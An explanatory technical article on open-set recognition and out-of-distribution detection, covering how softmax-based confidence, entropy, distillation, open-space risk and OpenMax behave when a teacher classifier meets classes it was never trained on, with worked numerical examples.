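# Open-set recognition when the teacher has never seen some classes

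## Known classes, unknown classes and the role of the teacher

Open-set recognition is the machine learning problem of handling inputs from classes that a classifier was not trained on. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of a fixed list of classes, then assigns every new input to a class on that list. An open-set classifier must also reject inputs whose true class is not on the list. A classifier acts as a teacher when a second model trains on its answers. If the teacher assigns a listed class to an input from an unlisted one, the second model may learn the same mistake.

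*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the basic problem using a classifier trained on dogs and cats that is then shown a fox. The fox looks somewhat like a dog, and the classifier can label it only as a dog or a cat.

### A fixed list and a fixed sum

A neural-network classifier first computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class on its list. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it as

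p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the logit of class i and the sum in the denominator runs over every class on the list. T is the temperature, normally 1; a higher value flattens the probabilities. Suppose the fox photograph produces a logit of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". At T = 1 the exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so "dog" gets 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88, and "cat" gets 0.12.

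The softmax denominator includes only the listed classes, so the two probabilities add up to one whatever the photograph shows, and no probability remains for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the difference between the logits, so scores of −2 and −4 give the same 0.88 and 0.12 as scores of 3 and 1. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trace part of the difficulty to probability itself. Total probability is fixed at one, so raising the probability of one outcome lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount, whereas adding a candidate to a plain set does not affect the standing of the others.

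### Known and unknown, near and far

A known class is one in a model's training set, and an unknown class is one the model never trained on. Both terms are relative to a model, so "fox" is unknown to the cat-and-dog classifier even if a wildlife park has another classifier that recognises foxes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) records the longer terms used in the open-set literature, which are "known known classes" for those present in training and "unknown unknown classes" for the rest.

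An input can also be unfamiliar without belonging to a new class. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training photographs showed dogs on grass. Researchers call this change in how inputs look covariate shift, and they call the appearance of a new class semantic shift. The classifier should still label the dog in the raincoat as a dog, but it should reject a fox if foxes were not among its training classes, although both pictures differ from anything in its training set.

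Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are unlike the training data, which in most of this literature means that they belong to a different class. Near OOD inputs resemble the known classes and far OOD inputs do not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, separates the two by content for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. It counts other photographs of specific objects as near OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far OOD.

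For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, *OpenOOD v1.5* found no clear dividing line of that sort and grouped the test sets by how hard they were for existing detectors. Near OOD is therefore harder than far OOD on ImageNet partly because the groups were defined that way. The grouping also differs between papers. *OpenOOD v1.5* puts iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and OpenImage-O in the far group, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists both as near. Two papers' results for "near OOD" may thus be based on very different images. The near case usually matters more for a teacher, because a collection of unlabelled pet photographs is more likely to contain foxes than house numbers.

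### Open-set recognition and its neighbours

In open-set recognition, a model must classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject the rest. A typical test trains a model on six of the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST collection and then shows it all ten. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection benchmarks usually treat a whole dataset as known and draw the unknown inputs from other datasets. Yang and colleagues think the two fields address the same problem and differ mostly in how they set up benchmarks. They add that OOD detection covers a wider range of learning tasks, and that open-set researchers discourage the use of extra training data because they seek theoretical bounds on open-space risk, roughly the danger of accepting inputs far from anything known. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran the methods of each field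 on the benchmarks of both and found that methods that did well on one field's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's.

Misclassification detection is a more distinct task. A classifier that labels a dark photograph of a dog "cat" has made an error on a known class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, distinguish whether the classifier will get an input wrong from whether the input comes from a different distribution. For the fox, the answer to both questions is yes, since every name on the list is wrong. For the dog in the raincoat, the answers can differ, because the picture is unusual but the classifier may still label it correctly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that much work on OOD detection claims to detect a classifier's errors but tests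 only whether a method can detect outliers, which are defined independently of the classifier. The objection has some force for teachers. Both kinds of mistake put wrong labels into a student's training data, but a better classifier with the same two names could label the dark dog correctly, while no classifier limited to those names could do so for the fox.

### Confidence, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

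The simplest measure of confidence is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, which is 0.88 for the fox above. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for both of their detection problems because correct answers on familiar inputs tend to have higher values. They also warned against taking it literally, since random noise fed to their digit classifier received an average MSP of 91%.

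Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities. It is H = −Σ p_i log p_i, with zero probabilities contributing nothing. A classifier with four names, say cat, dog, rabbit and horse, shows the range:

| Prediction | Probabilities | MSP | Entropy (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Split between two | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |

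In the middle row, each probability of 0.5 contributes −0.5 × log 0.5, about 0.35, so the entropy is about 0.69. With only two names, an even split is uniform, so 0.69 is the maximum entropy. The fox, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for those two names, has an entropy of 0.37.

A model's prediction can have high entropy for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone might give even odds in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but nothing can settle the toss before the coin lands. Similarly, a photograph so blurred that it could show a cat or a dog causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a photograph of a fox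 causes epistemic uncertainty in a model trained without foxes.

Entropy on its own does not separate these cases, as a small calculation makes plain. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give the standard decomposition for a collection of models whose predictions one averages:

entropy of the average prediction = disagreement among the models + average entropy of each model

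The disagreement term (formally, the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters) represents epistemic uncertainty, and the last term represents aleatoric uncertainty. If two models both assign a blurred pet a probability of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, their average prediction has entropy 0.69, all of it in the last term. If one model instead assigns the fox a probability of 1 for dog and the other a probability of 1 for cat, the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is in the disagreement term. A single network can't be used to measure this disagreement. Mukhoti and colleagues found that a single network's entropy was high for deliberately ambiguous digits, as it should be, but arbitrary for pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen. Across networks trained on the same data, the entropy for the same OOD input ranged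 from low to high.

Textbooks call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible with more data. The fox does not fit this division neatly, because more photographs of cats and dogs would not teach the classifier what a fox is, and its list of classes has no place for a labelled fox. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define the two kinds of uncertainty for a fixed set of possible outcomes, and they concede that when new classes can appear, even assessing uncertainty becomes difficult if not impossible. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) adds that what is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. The fox is therefore a case of epistemic uncertainty in the sense that the model lacks the relevant data, but reducing that uncertainty requires adding a class to the list as well as more examples.

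### How researchers score rejection

A classifier can reject unknown inputs by declining to answer when a score, such as MSP, falls below a chosen threshold. AUROC, one of the two main measures of performance, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random known-class input scores as more familiar than a random unknown-class input; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three photographs of pets (known) have MSPs of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two of foxes (unknown) have 0.88 and 0.70. The pet scores higher in five of the six possible pet-fox pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

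FPR95 is the share of unknown-class inputs that the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. Some papers treat the OOD inputs as the positive class instead. Zhang and colleagues do this, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged, but FPR95 figures are comparable only under the same convention.

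A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a poor FPR95. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones. On Textures, a far OOD set, the AUROC is 96.74% and the FPR95 is 18.17%. On NINCO, a hand-picked near OOD set, the AUROC is 84.16% but the FPR95 is 60.90%, which means that a threshold that accepts 95% of one group also accepts well over half of the other, whichever group counts as positive.

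Neither measure depends on how common the unknown classes are, although their frequency matters a good deal for a teacher. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 60% screens 10,000 unlabelled photographs of pets and foxes. If 100 show foxes, the detector accepts about 60 of them along with some 9,400 pets, so foxes make up under 1% of the accepted photographs. If 5,000 show foxes, it accepts about 3,000 of them along with 4,750 pets, and nearly 40% of the accepted photographs are wrongly labelled.

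### Teacher and student

A teacher is a model whose outputs serve as training targets for another model, the student. The transfer set is the collection of inputs, usually unlabelled, for which the teacher produces these targets. A target can be a soft label, which is the teacher's full probability vector ("0.88 dog, 0.12 cat" for the fox), or a pseudo-label, which keeps only the top class and treats it as the truth ("dog").

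Training on soft labels is known as distillation. Hinton and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that small probabilities carry information. One handwritten 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse, so the student can learn which 2s look like which other digits. They raise the temperature so that these tiny values influence training. For the fox, a temperature of 4 softens 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.62 and 0.38.

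Each training step changes the student's logit for class i in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's, and the changes stop only when the two match. A student that matches the teacher exactly will therefore also give this fox an 88% probability of being a dog. Hinton and colleagues improved distillation by also using the correct labels where they had them, but neither of the two class names here is correct for a fox, so the student trains on foxes without ever seeing them labelled as foxes.

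### The omitted digit, and the reverse case

One experiment in the same paper seems at first to be evidence that a student can learn a class it was never shown. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, on all 60,000 MNIST training images. It made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network, with two layers of 800 units each, made 146 errors when trained without regularisation and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

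They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it recognised about 87% of the images of a digit it had never seen. Most of the errors occurred because training had left the student's bias for "3", a constant added to that class's logit, much too low. Raising the bias by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, 14 of them on 3s, so the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. In a harsher version, the transfer set held only 7s and 8s. The student then got 47.3% of the test images wrong, and reducing its biases for those two digits by 7.6 lowered this to 13.2%.

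The corrected figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because Hinton and colleagues chose the shifts that gave the best results on the test set, which contains the missing digits. The uncorrected 87% does not depend on that choice and is still striking.

But the teacher in this experiment had been trained on 3s. Its soft labels had an entry for "3" on every image, and an 8 or a 5 that resembled a 3 would get a little probability there. The student also had an output for "3", and only the bias of that output needed correcting. In the fox example, the transfer set contains foxes but the teacher has no fox class. Its soft labels have no entry that covers foxes, unless it has a single dustbin class for everything outside its subject, as the specialist models in the same paper do. A student that copies the teacher's list of two classes has no fox output whose bias could be raised.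 If the student does have a fox output, from other training data, the target for that output is zero on every fox the teacher labels.

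## What a classifier reports about classes it has never seen

A teacher with no fox class will mislabel a photograph of a fox, but its probabilities may still differ from those it gives for known classes such as cat or dog. MSP tends to be lower and entropy higher for unknown classes, so either score could help keep the photograph out of the student's training data. But for some unknown classes, neither score changes much. The features that a network learns in order to tell its known classes apart explain both outcomes.

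### The first tests of softmax confidence

In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on image, text and speech classifiers. For images, they trained a classifier on one collection and used images from another collection, or random noise, as the unfamiliar inputs. One of their text tests was closer to the fox example. They trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts, and measured how well MSP separated posts on those subjects from posts on the other five. They did the same with two sets of Reuters news stories.

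| Known classes | Unknown inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on the unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters (notMNIST) | 85% | 92% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 withheld subjects | 75% | 65% |
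| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 withheld subjects | 92% | 72% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 withheld subjects | 95% | 47% |

Every AUROC is well above chance, and the newsgroup result is the weakest. In about a quarter of random pairs, the post on a withheld subject had a higher MSP than the post on a known one. This may be partly because some of the 20 newsgroups are closely related (two cover the hardware of rival makes of personal computer).

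The last column supports their warning against taking MSP literally. A digit classifier gave printed characters an average MSP of 92%, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept many of them. The AUROC for these characters is still 85% because real digits usually scored even higher.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on blog posts. Its AUROC was 61%, one of the lowest figures in the paper, and its mean MSP on the blog posts was 93%. Blog posts contain nouns and verbs too, so many of those confident answers may have been correct, and the result is evidence more about a new style of text than about new classes.

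Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a relative of entropy, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution. It measures how far a prediction is from an even spread over the K classes:

KL = Σ p_i log(p_i / (1/K)) = log K − H

For any one classifier, log K is constant, so ranking inputs by this divergence reverses their ranking by entropy. They reported that the divergence's detection results were highly correlated with those of MSP, and they kept MSP, the simpler score.

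### How the scale of the logits changes entropy

Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the high confidence to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The table below shows this effect for a classifier with three classes. Each row multiplies the logits (2, 1, 0) by a different number. Entropy is in nats, which use natural logarithms, and its maximum for three classes is log 3, or about 1.10.

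| Multiplier | Logits | MSP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | over 0.999 | 0.0005 |

A logit is a weighted sum of the network's final-layer features, plus a constant bias. If the biases are zero, tripling every feature triples every logit. The proportions of the features and the top-ranked class stay the same, but entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.21. The prediction for an unfamiliar input can therefore look more certain than the prediction for a familiar one merely because the unfamiliar input produces larger features, or less certain because it produces smaller ones.

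### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this scaling effect as a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from these units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) writes the logits in one region as Vx + a, where V has a row of slopes for each class and a holds the constants.

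Now take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are only finitely many regions, the scaled input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes i and j is

α (V_i − V_j)·x + (a_i − a_j)

The second term is fixed and the first grows with α, so the leading class's margin over the others keeps growing. Its probability approaches one and the entropy approaches zero. The table above is the special case in which the constants are zero.

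The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the final region, because the gap between their scores would then stay fixed and neither could outgrow the other. It covers only almost every input, because in a few exact directions the slopes differ but their difference adds nothing to the gap. α must also be free to grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, and the survey notes that bounded inputs rule out arbitrarily high confidence. For images, Hein and colleagues instead offered a training method that lowers confidence away from the data.

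The theorem rules out a general tendency for ReLU networks to become less confident farther from the training data, but it implies nothing definite about a fox in an ordinary photograph.

Small diagrams often show the same effect. In *GIM*, Amit, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) trained a network on three clusters of points in a plane and then gave it a fourth. The fourth cluster fell inside the region for class 3, and the network assigned it to that class with high confidence. The network also had high confidence across large empty parts of the plane. In two dimensions, most places where an unfamiliar point can fall are deeper inside some class's region.

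### Why deep networks are often unsure about unfamiliar images

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, think such diagrams mislead. Softmax confidence, measured by either MSP or entropy, achieves AUROCs of 75% to 99% across common image tests, and methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. Unlike Hein and colleagues, they use "far" to mean an unfamiliar collection of images with ordinary pixel values, since a simple check of the pixel range would catch an image multiplied by a large number.

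Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns the final layer. Each class has a list of weights there, which one can picture as an arrow, and the input's features form another arrow. Apart from the bias, the logit is

length of the weight arrow × length of the feature arrow × cosine of the angle between them

Pearce and colleagues found that the weight arrows in trained networks had similar lengths and were spread almost evenly in direction, and that the biases were small. If K arrows are spread perfectly evenly, the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1), so three arrows are 120 degrees apart. With many classes the spread is less even, because related classes, such as dog breeds, share features.

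Suppose three classes have this ideal arrangement and the two lengths multiply to 4. A feature arrow that points at class 1 gives logits of 4, −2 and −2, and an MSP of 0.995. If the arrow keeps its length but points midway between classes 1 and 2, the logits become 2, 2 and −4, and the MSP drops to 0.50. If it still points at class 1 but shrinks to a quarter of its length, the logits are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the MSP is 0.69. So confidence falls when the features are weak, and also when their combination matches no class.

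The second part of the explanation is that unfamiliar images tend to produce such features. The later layers of a deep network filter for whatever traits distinguish the training classes. An image from elsewhere is unlikely to contain those traits at full strength, and any it does contain are rarely in the usual combination. Pearce and colleagues measured both effects in trained networks and found that feature arrows for unfamiliar images tended to be shorter and to point less directly at any class.

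Their experiment on three classes of MNIST digits isolates the first part. They fixed the final-layer weights of a small network in several arrangements, trained the remaining layers on the digits, and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as the unfamiliar input. Every arrangement classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only the ideal arrangement and the one the network learned when its final layer was free to train gave a high AUROC. Accuracy on the known classes therefore did not predict how well confidence would separate them from the unknown ones.

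Clothing looks very different from digits, however, so a fourth digit would have been a harder test. Mukhoti and colleagues had also found that a single network's entropy was arbitrary on the same kind of clothing pictures. Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the training data, since Mukhoti and colleagues used data full of ambiguous digits, while the standard datasets Pearce and colleagues used contained few. This is plausible, because a network that often sees ambiguous digits learns to give intermediate probabilities to known inputs, so those probabilities no longer distinguish unfamiliar inputs.

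Pearce and colleagues also found that the runaway extrapolation described by the theorem contributed less to the failures than overlap, in which unfamiliar images produce the same final-layer features as training images. Networks pretrained on other data showed less overlap.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) generalise from similar behaviour in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They propose that logit-based detectors work by registering the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A cat-and-dog network may respond only weakly to a fox's mixture of ears, fur and muzzle, which gives small logits and high entropy. But if a dog stands next to the fox, the dog supplies all the familiar features the network needs for high confidence, and the fox makes little difference to the score. On this hypothesis, a new class is hardest to detect when it has the features the network uses to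 recognise an old one, whatever other features it has.

### Entropy or the top probability

With two classes, entropy and MSP always rank inputs in the same order, because the top probability determines the other one. With more classes, they can disagree. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives its top class a probability of 0.5. If a single class gets the other half, entropy is 0.69 nats. If the other half is spread evenly over the remaining 999 classes, entropy is 4.15 nats. MSP is 0.5 in both cases, so entropy works better if unknown classes tend to produce more scattered predictions.

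In the largest comparison, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv tested 484 publicly available classifiers whose known classes were ImageNet's 1,000 (*Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, 2022). They extended the tests on unknown classes to 525 classifiers in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023).

They took their unknown classes from ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection that includes the original 1,000. They removed those 1,000 and any class that was a broader or narrower version of one of them, such as "bear" when "brown bear" was on the list. In the 2022 study this left 12,563 classes with 200 images each. They then graded the classes by difficulty, separately for each classifier:

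1. They computed the classifier's average confidence on 150 images from each unknown class. A high average meant a hard class.
2. They sorted the classes by this average and formed overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbours.
3. They picked 11 groups at equal steps through the sorted list, from level 0 (easiest) to level 10 (hardest).
4. They measured AUROC for each group with the 50 images per class that they had held back.

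When they switched from MSP to entropy, they repeated the whole procedure with entropy as the measure of confidence. Otherwise the hardest groups would have contained the classes that were hardest for MSP in particular, and the comparison would have favoured entropy.

Entropy improved detection in most cases, and for the median classifier it helped at every level except 7, 8 and 9. Galil and colleagues reported the gains only as box plots, which show that some classifiers did worse with entropy. Each score had its own set of hard classes, so the comparison does not establish which of the two would do better on the same fox photographs. The results suggest a modest preference for entropy when there are many known classes, with less reason for it when the unknown classes are fairly hard.

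The choice of score affects detection far less than the choice of unknown classes. Detection fell steadily from level 0 to level 10, where it was close to chance for all the models. The design partly explains this, because level 10 consists of the classes on which each classifier had already shown the most confidence. Still, each classifier has about a thousand unknown classes that its confidence can hardly separate from the known ones.

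Which unknown classes are hard to detect depends heavily on the classifier. In the 2023 study, Galil and colleagues found that most unknown classes appeared at each level of difficulty for at least one model. A few were hard for nearly every model. The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, which is on the ImageNet list, and every model labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs "monarch". Because difficulty varies so much between models, they criticise ImageNet-O, an earlier test set whose makers chose images that fooled one network, ResNet-50, when it used MSP. ResNet-50 did worse on that set than any other model in the study, and many others did well.

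More accurate classifiers were generally better detectors. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8, but only between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the models. Distillation also helped. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and training, except that one had learned from a teacher. At most levels above 3, distillation brought a larger gain than the other training methods they examined. In their 2022 study, it improved confidence on known classes even when the teacher's own confidence was a much poorer guide to its errors. These comparisons did not test the effect of having the teacher label images from unknown classes for the student, so the fox problem remains open. They do make it unlikely that copying a teacher routinely harms a student's confidence scores.

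### Ambiguous inputs and new classes

A filter based on entropy can remove the wrong inputs, because entropy responds to ambiguity as well as to novelty. The cat-and-dog classifier's prediction for the fox had an entropy of 0.37 nats, against 0.69 for a blurred pet to which it gave equal probabilities of cat and dog. A filter that discards everything above 0.5 nats will discard the pet and keep the fox, even though only the pet's soft label was a reasonable target for a student. Any threshold low enough to remove the fox will also remove the pet.

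MSP and all other scores that depend only on the probabilities have the same weakness. If a known input and an unknown one receive the same probabilities, no score based on those probabilities can separate them. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore use entropy only to measure ambiguity. They estimate unfamiliarity from the density of the training data around an input's features, which is a form of distance score.

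The confusion also appears in ordinary photographs. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several of its classes. A picture of a desk, for example, may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, any of which would be a correct answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used human annotations to find such pictures and confirmed that classifiers were markedly less certain about them than about other images from known classes. They then tried to separate these pictures from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the 1,000 used in training. The AUROC was only about 0.6, even though all the pictures with several objects came from the training distribution.

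### Whether the scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues go further and argue that no adjustment to these scores can make them reliable. Training a classifier to tell cats from dogs encourages it to learn whatever distinguishes the two, but not what distinguishes both from everything else. If an aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates dogs from cats, the classifier may label it "dog" with high confidence. A rejection rule needs the probability that the input comes from outside the known classes. Scores computed from logits instead measure uncertainty about which known class fits, and scores computed from features measure how unusual those features are.

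Li and colleagues ran two small experiments that illustrate the argument. They trained one network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. When shown clear pictures of dogs, it labelled them "truck" with high confidence, and its maximum softmax probabilities for dogs overlapped entirely with those for real trucks. They trained another network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs were almost the same as for cats, and a standard distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. This is largely expected, because the network's training never required it to tell dogs from cats.

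For larger networks they measured FPR95, here the share of unknown inputs accepted. MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5% across 14 networks, with ImageNet as the known classes and three collections of unknown images. On ImageNet-OOD it was 83.2% for ResNet-18, a small network, and 56.2% for the largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a huge collection of internet images. On one category of textures, "striped", every logit-based score they tried performed about as well as guessing.

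They also tried to measure how much of the error is unavoidable. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate known from unknown images using their final-layer features. A real detector cannot train on the unknown classes it will meet. They reason that if even the oracle fails on new images from both groups, the features lack the information needed to separate them, and no score based on those features can do so. They define irreducible error as 1 minus the oracle's AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, it exceeded 5 points even for the largest DINOv2 network.

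The "irreducible" error is measured with a linear oracle, which finds only differences that a flat boundary can separate, so a more flexible oracle might recover some of it. The figure also applies to only one trained network and one set of unknown classes. Li and colleagues found that the error shrank slowly as networks and their training data grew. Training a different teacher can therefore reduce the error, which is irreducible only for someone who must use a given teacher and can choose only the score.

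A second source of error is that most features are irrelevant to any given unknown class. When Li and colleagues used the unknown images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the distance score improved by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so someone who doesn't know which unknown classes will appear has no sure way of choosing directions.

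A simple calculation shows the same dependence. Suppose known inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and unknown inputs come from an equally wide curve centred on 2. The values −1 and 1 are equally common among known inputs, so a perfect model of the known data gives them the same familiarity score. But 1 is equally likely under both curves, while −1 is about 55 times likelier under the known curve. If the unknown curve were centred on −2 instead, the results for −1 and 1 would be swapped. Even a perfect model of the known data therefore can't determine which inputs to reject without some assumption about the unknown ones.

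Li and colleagues raise a related objection to using epistemic uncertainty to detect new classes, which many researchers regard as the principled approach. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as known-class data accumulate, but unseen classes such as foxes do not become any rarer. In their test, which treated only a network's final layer as uncertain, detection got worse as labelled images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks were added, and approached that of a single ordinary network. Separately trained networks in an ensemble can also differ in their features, so the test is weaker evidence against ensembles than the argument behind it.

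A score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful. Uncertainty about the listed names often accompanies novelty, and Pearce and colleagues explain why: a network's features usually respond weakly, or in odd combinations, to things it was not trained to recognise. Without this correlation, an AUROC of 92% or 95% on withheld news subjects would be hard to explain. Li and colleagues themselves describe MSP as highly competitive with later methods. Their argument is compatible with the correlation being useful, but it means that the correlation is not guaranteed to hold for a particular unknown class. It disappears in their examples and in the case of the viceroy butterfly.

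Some of their evidence is also less relevant to new classes than it looks. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MSP accepted about 96% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a collection based on image captions. The captions are a new kind of text for the model, but SNLI uses the same three labels as the model's training data, so a confident answer can be right. If a teacher rejected all these pairs, its student would miss out on good labels.

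Li and colleagues compared 54 image classifiers and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21k were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, with almost no difference in accuracy on the known classes. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21k, so the pretrained networks had already learned features for the supposedly unknown classes, which were missing only from their final list of labels. Similarly, a cat-and-dog teacher that was once trained on labeled foxes may give foxes low confidence, but that is weak evidence about how it will treat an animal absent from both rounds of training.

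## Scoring and rejecting unknown classes with a finished classifier

Someone who downloads a trained teacher may be unable to retrain it but can still compute a rejection score from its outputs. MSP and entropy use only the final probabilities. Other scores use the logits, or the features behind them, which can contain signs of novelty that are missing from the probabilities.

### Open-space risk

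Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the field its formal account of what goes wrong when a classifier accepts too much. They call the region far from all known training examples open space. Let f(x) be 1 where a classifier accepts an input as a given class and 0 elsewhere. Its open-space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where O is open space and S is a large ball containing the class's training examples and all the open space that the classifier accepts. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies far from any training data. Scheirer and colleagues look for the f that minimises this risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data.

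Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, the dogs in its training data have values between 4 and 6, and anything more than 1 unit outside that range counts as open space. A rule that accepts every value from 3 to 20 as "dog" covers a length of 17, of which 13 is open space, so its risk is 13/17, or 0.76. A rule that accepts only values from 3 to 8 has a risk of 1/5, or 0.2. An ordinary softmax classifier resembles the wider rule, because the region where it assigns high confidence to "dog" extends without limit.

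The definition doesn't specify how to measure distance, or whether to measure it between pixels, features or logits. It also weights all of open space equally, regardless of where unknown inputs are likely to fall. A fox whose feature value is 5 lies among the dogs, so neither rule can reject it.

### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), Bendale and Boult applied this idea to deep networks by replacing softmax with OpenMax. OpenMax uses the activation vector, the list of class scores that a network passes to softmax. They argue that the whole list is informative, not only its largest entry. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. A high hammerhead score without this usual pattern in the other scores is therefore suspicious.

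The preparation uses only training images that the network classified correctly:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of its images to get a mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each image's vector to its class mean.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest of these distances (the 20 largest, in the ImageNet experiments). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests this distribution. The fit gives W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where τ, λ and κ set its position, scale and shape. W is near 0 for ordinary distances and near 1 for distances that would be extreme even for that class.

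OpenMax then processes each new input as follows:

1. Rank the classes by activation and select the top α of them.
2. Reduce the activation of the class at rank i by the fraction (α − i)/α × W(d), where d is the input's distance from that class's mean.
3. Add up everything removed and make the total the activation of an extra class, "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to the enlarged list. Reject the input if "unknown" comes first, or if the winning probability is below a threshold ε.

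The paper's printed formula for the reduction uses the bare exponential instead of W, so it would penalise inputs close to the mean. The version above follows the paper's verbal description.

Suppose a fox gets activations of 6 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for horse. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.95. If α is 3 and W is 0.9 for both dog and cat, the dog activation falls by 2/3 × 0.9, or 60%, to 2.4. The cat activation falls by 1/3 × 0.9, or 30%, to 2.1, and the horse activation stays at 1. The activation for "unknown" is the sum of the amounts removed, 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5. Its probability is then 0.80, that of "dog" is 0.10, and OpenMax rejects the fox. If the fox's activations had been typical of a dog, W for dog would have been close to 0 and the answer would have stayed "dog", with a probability of about 0.95.

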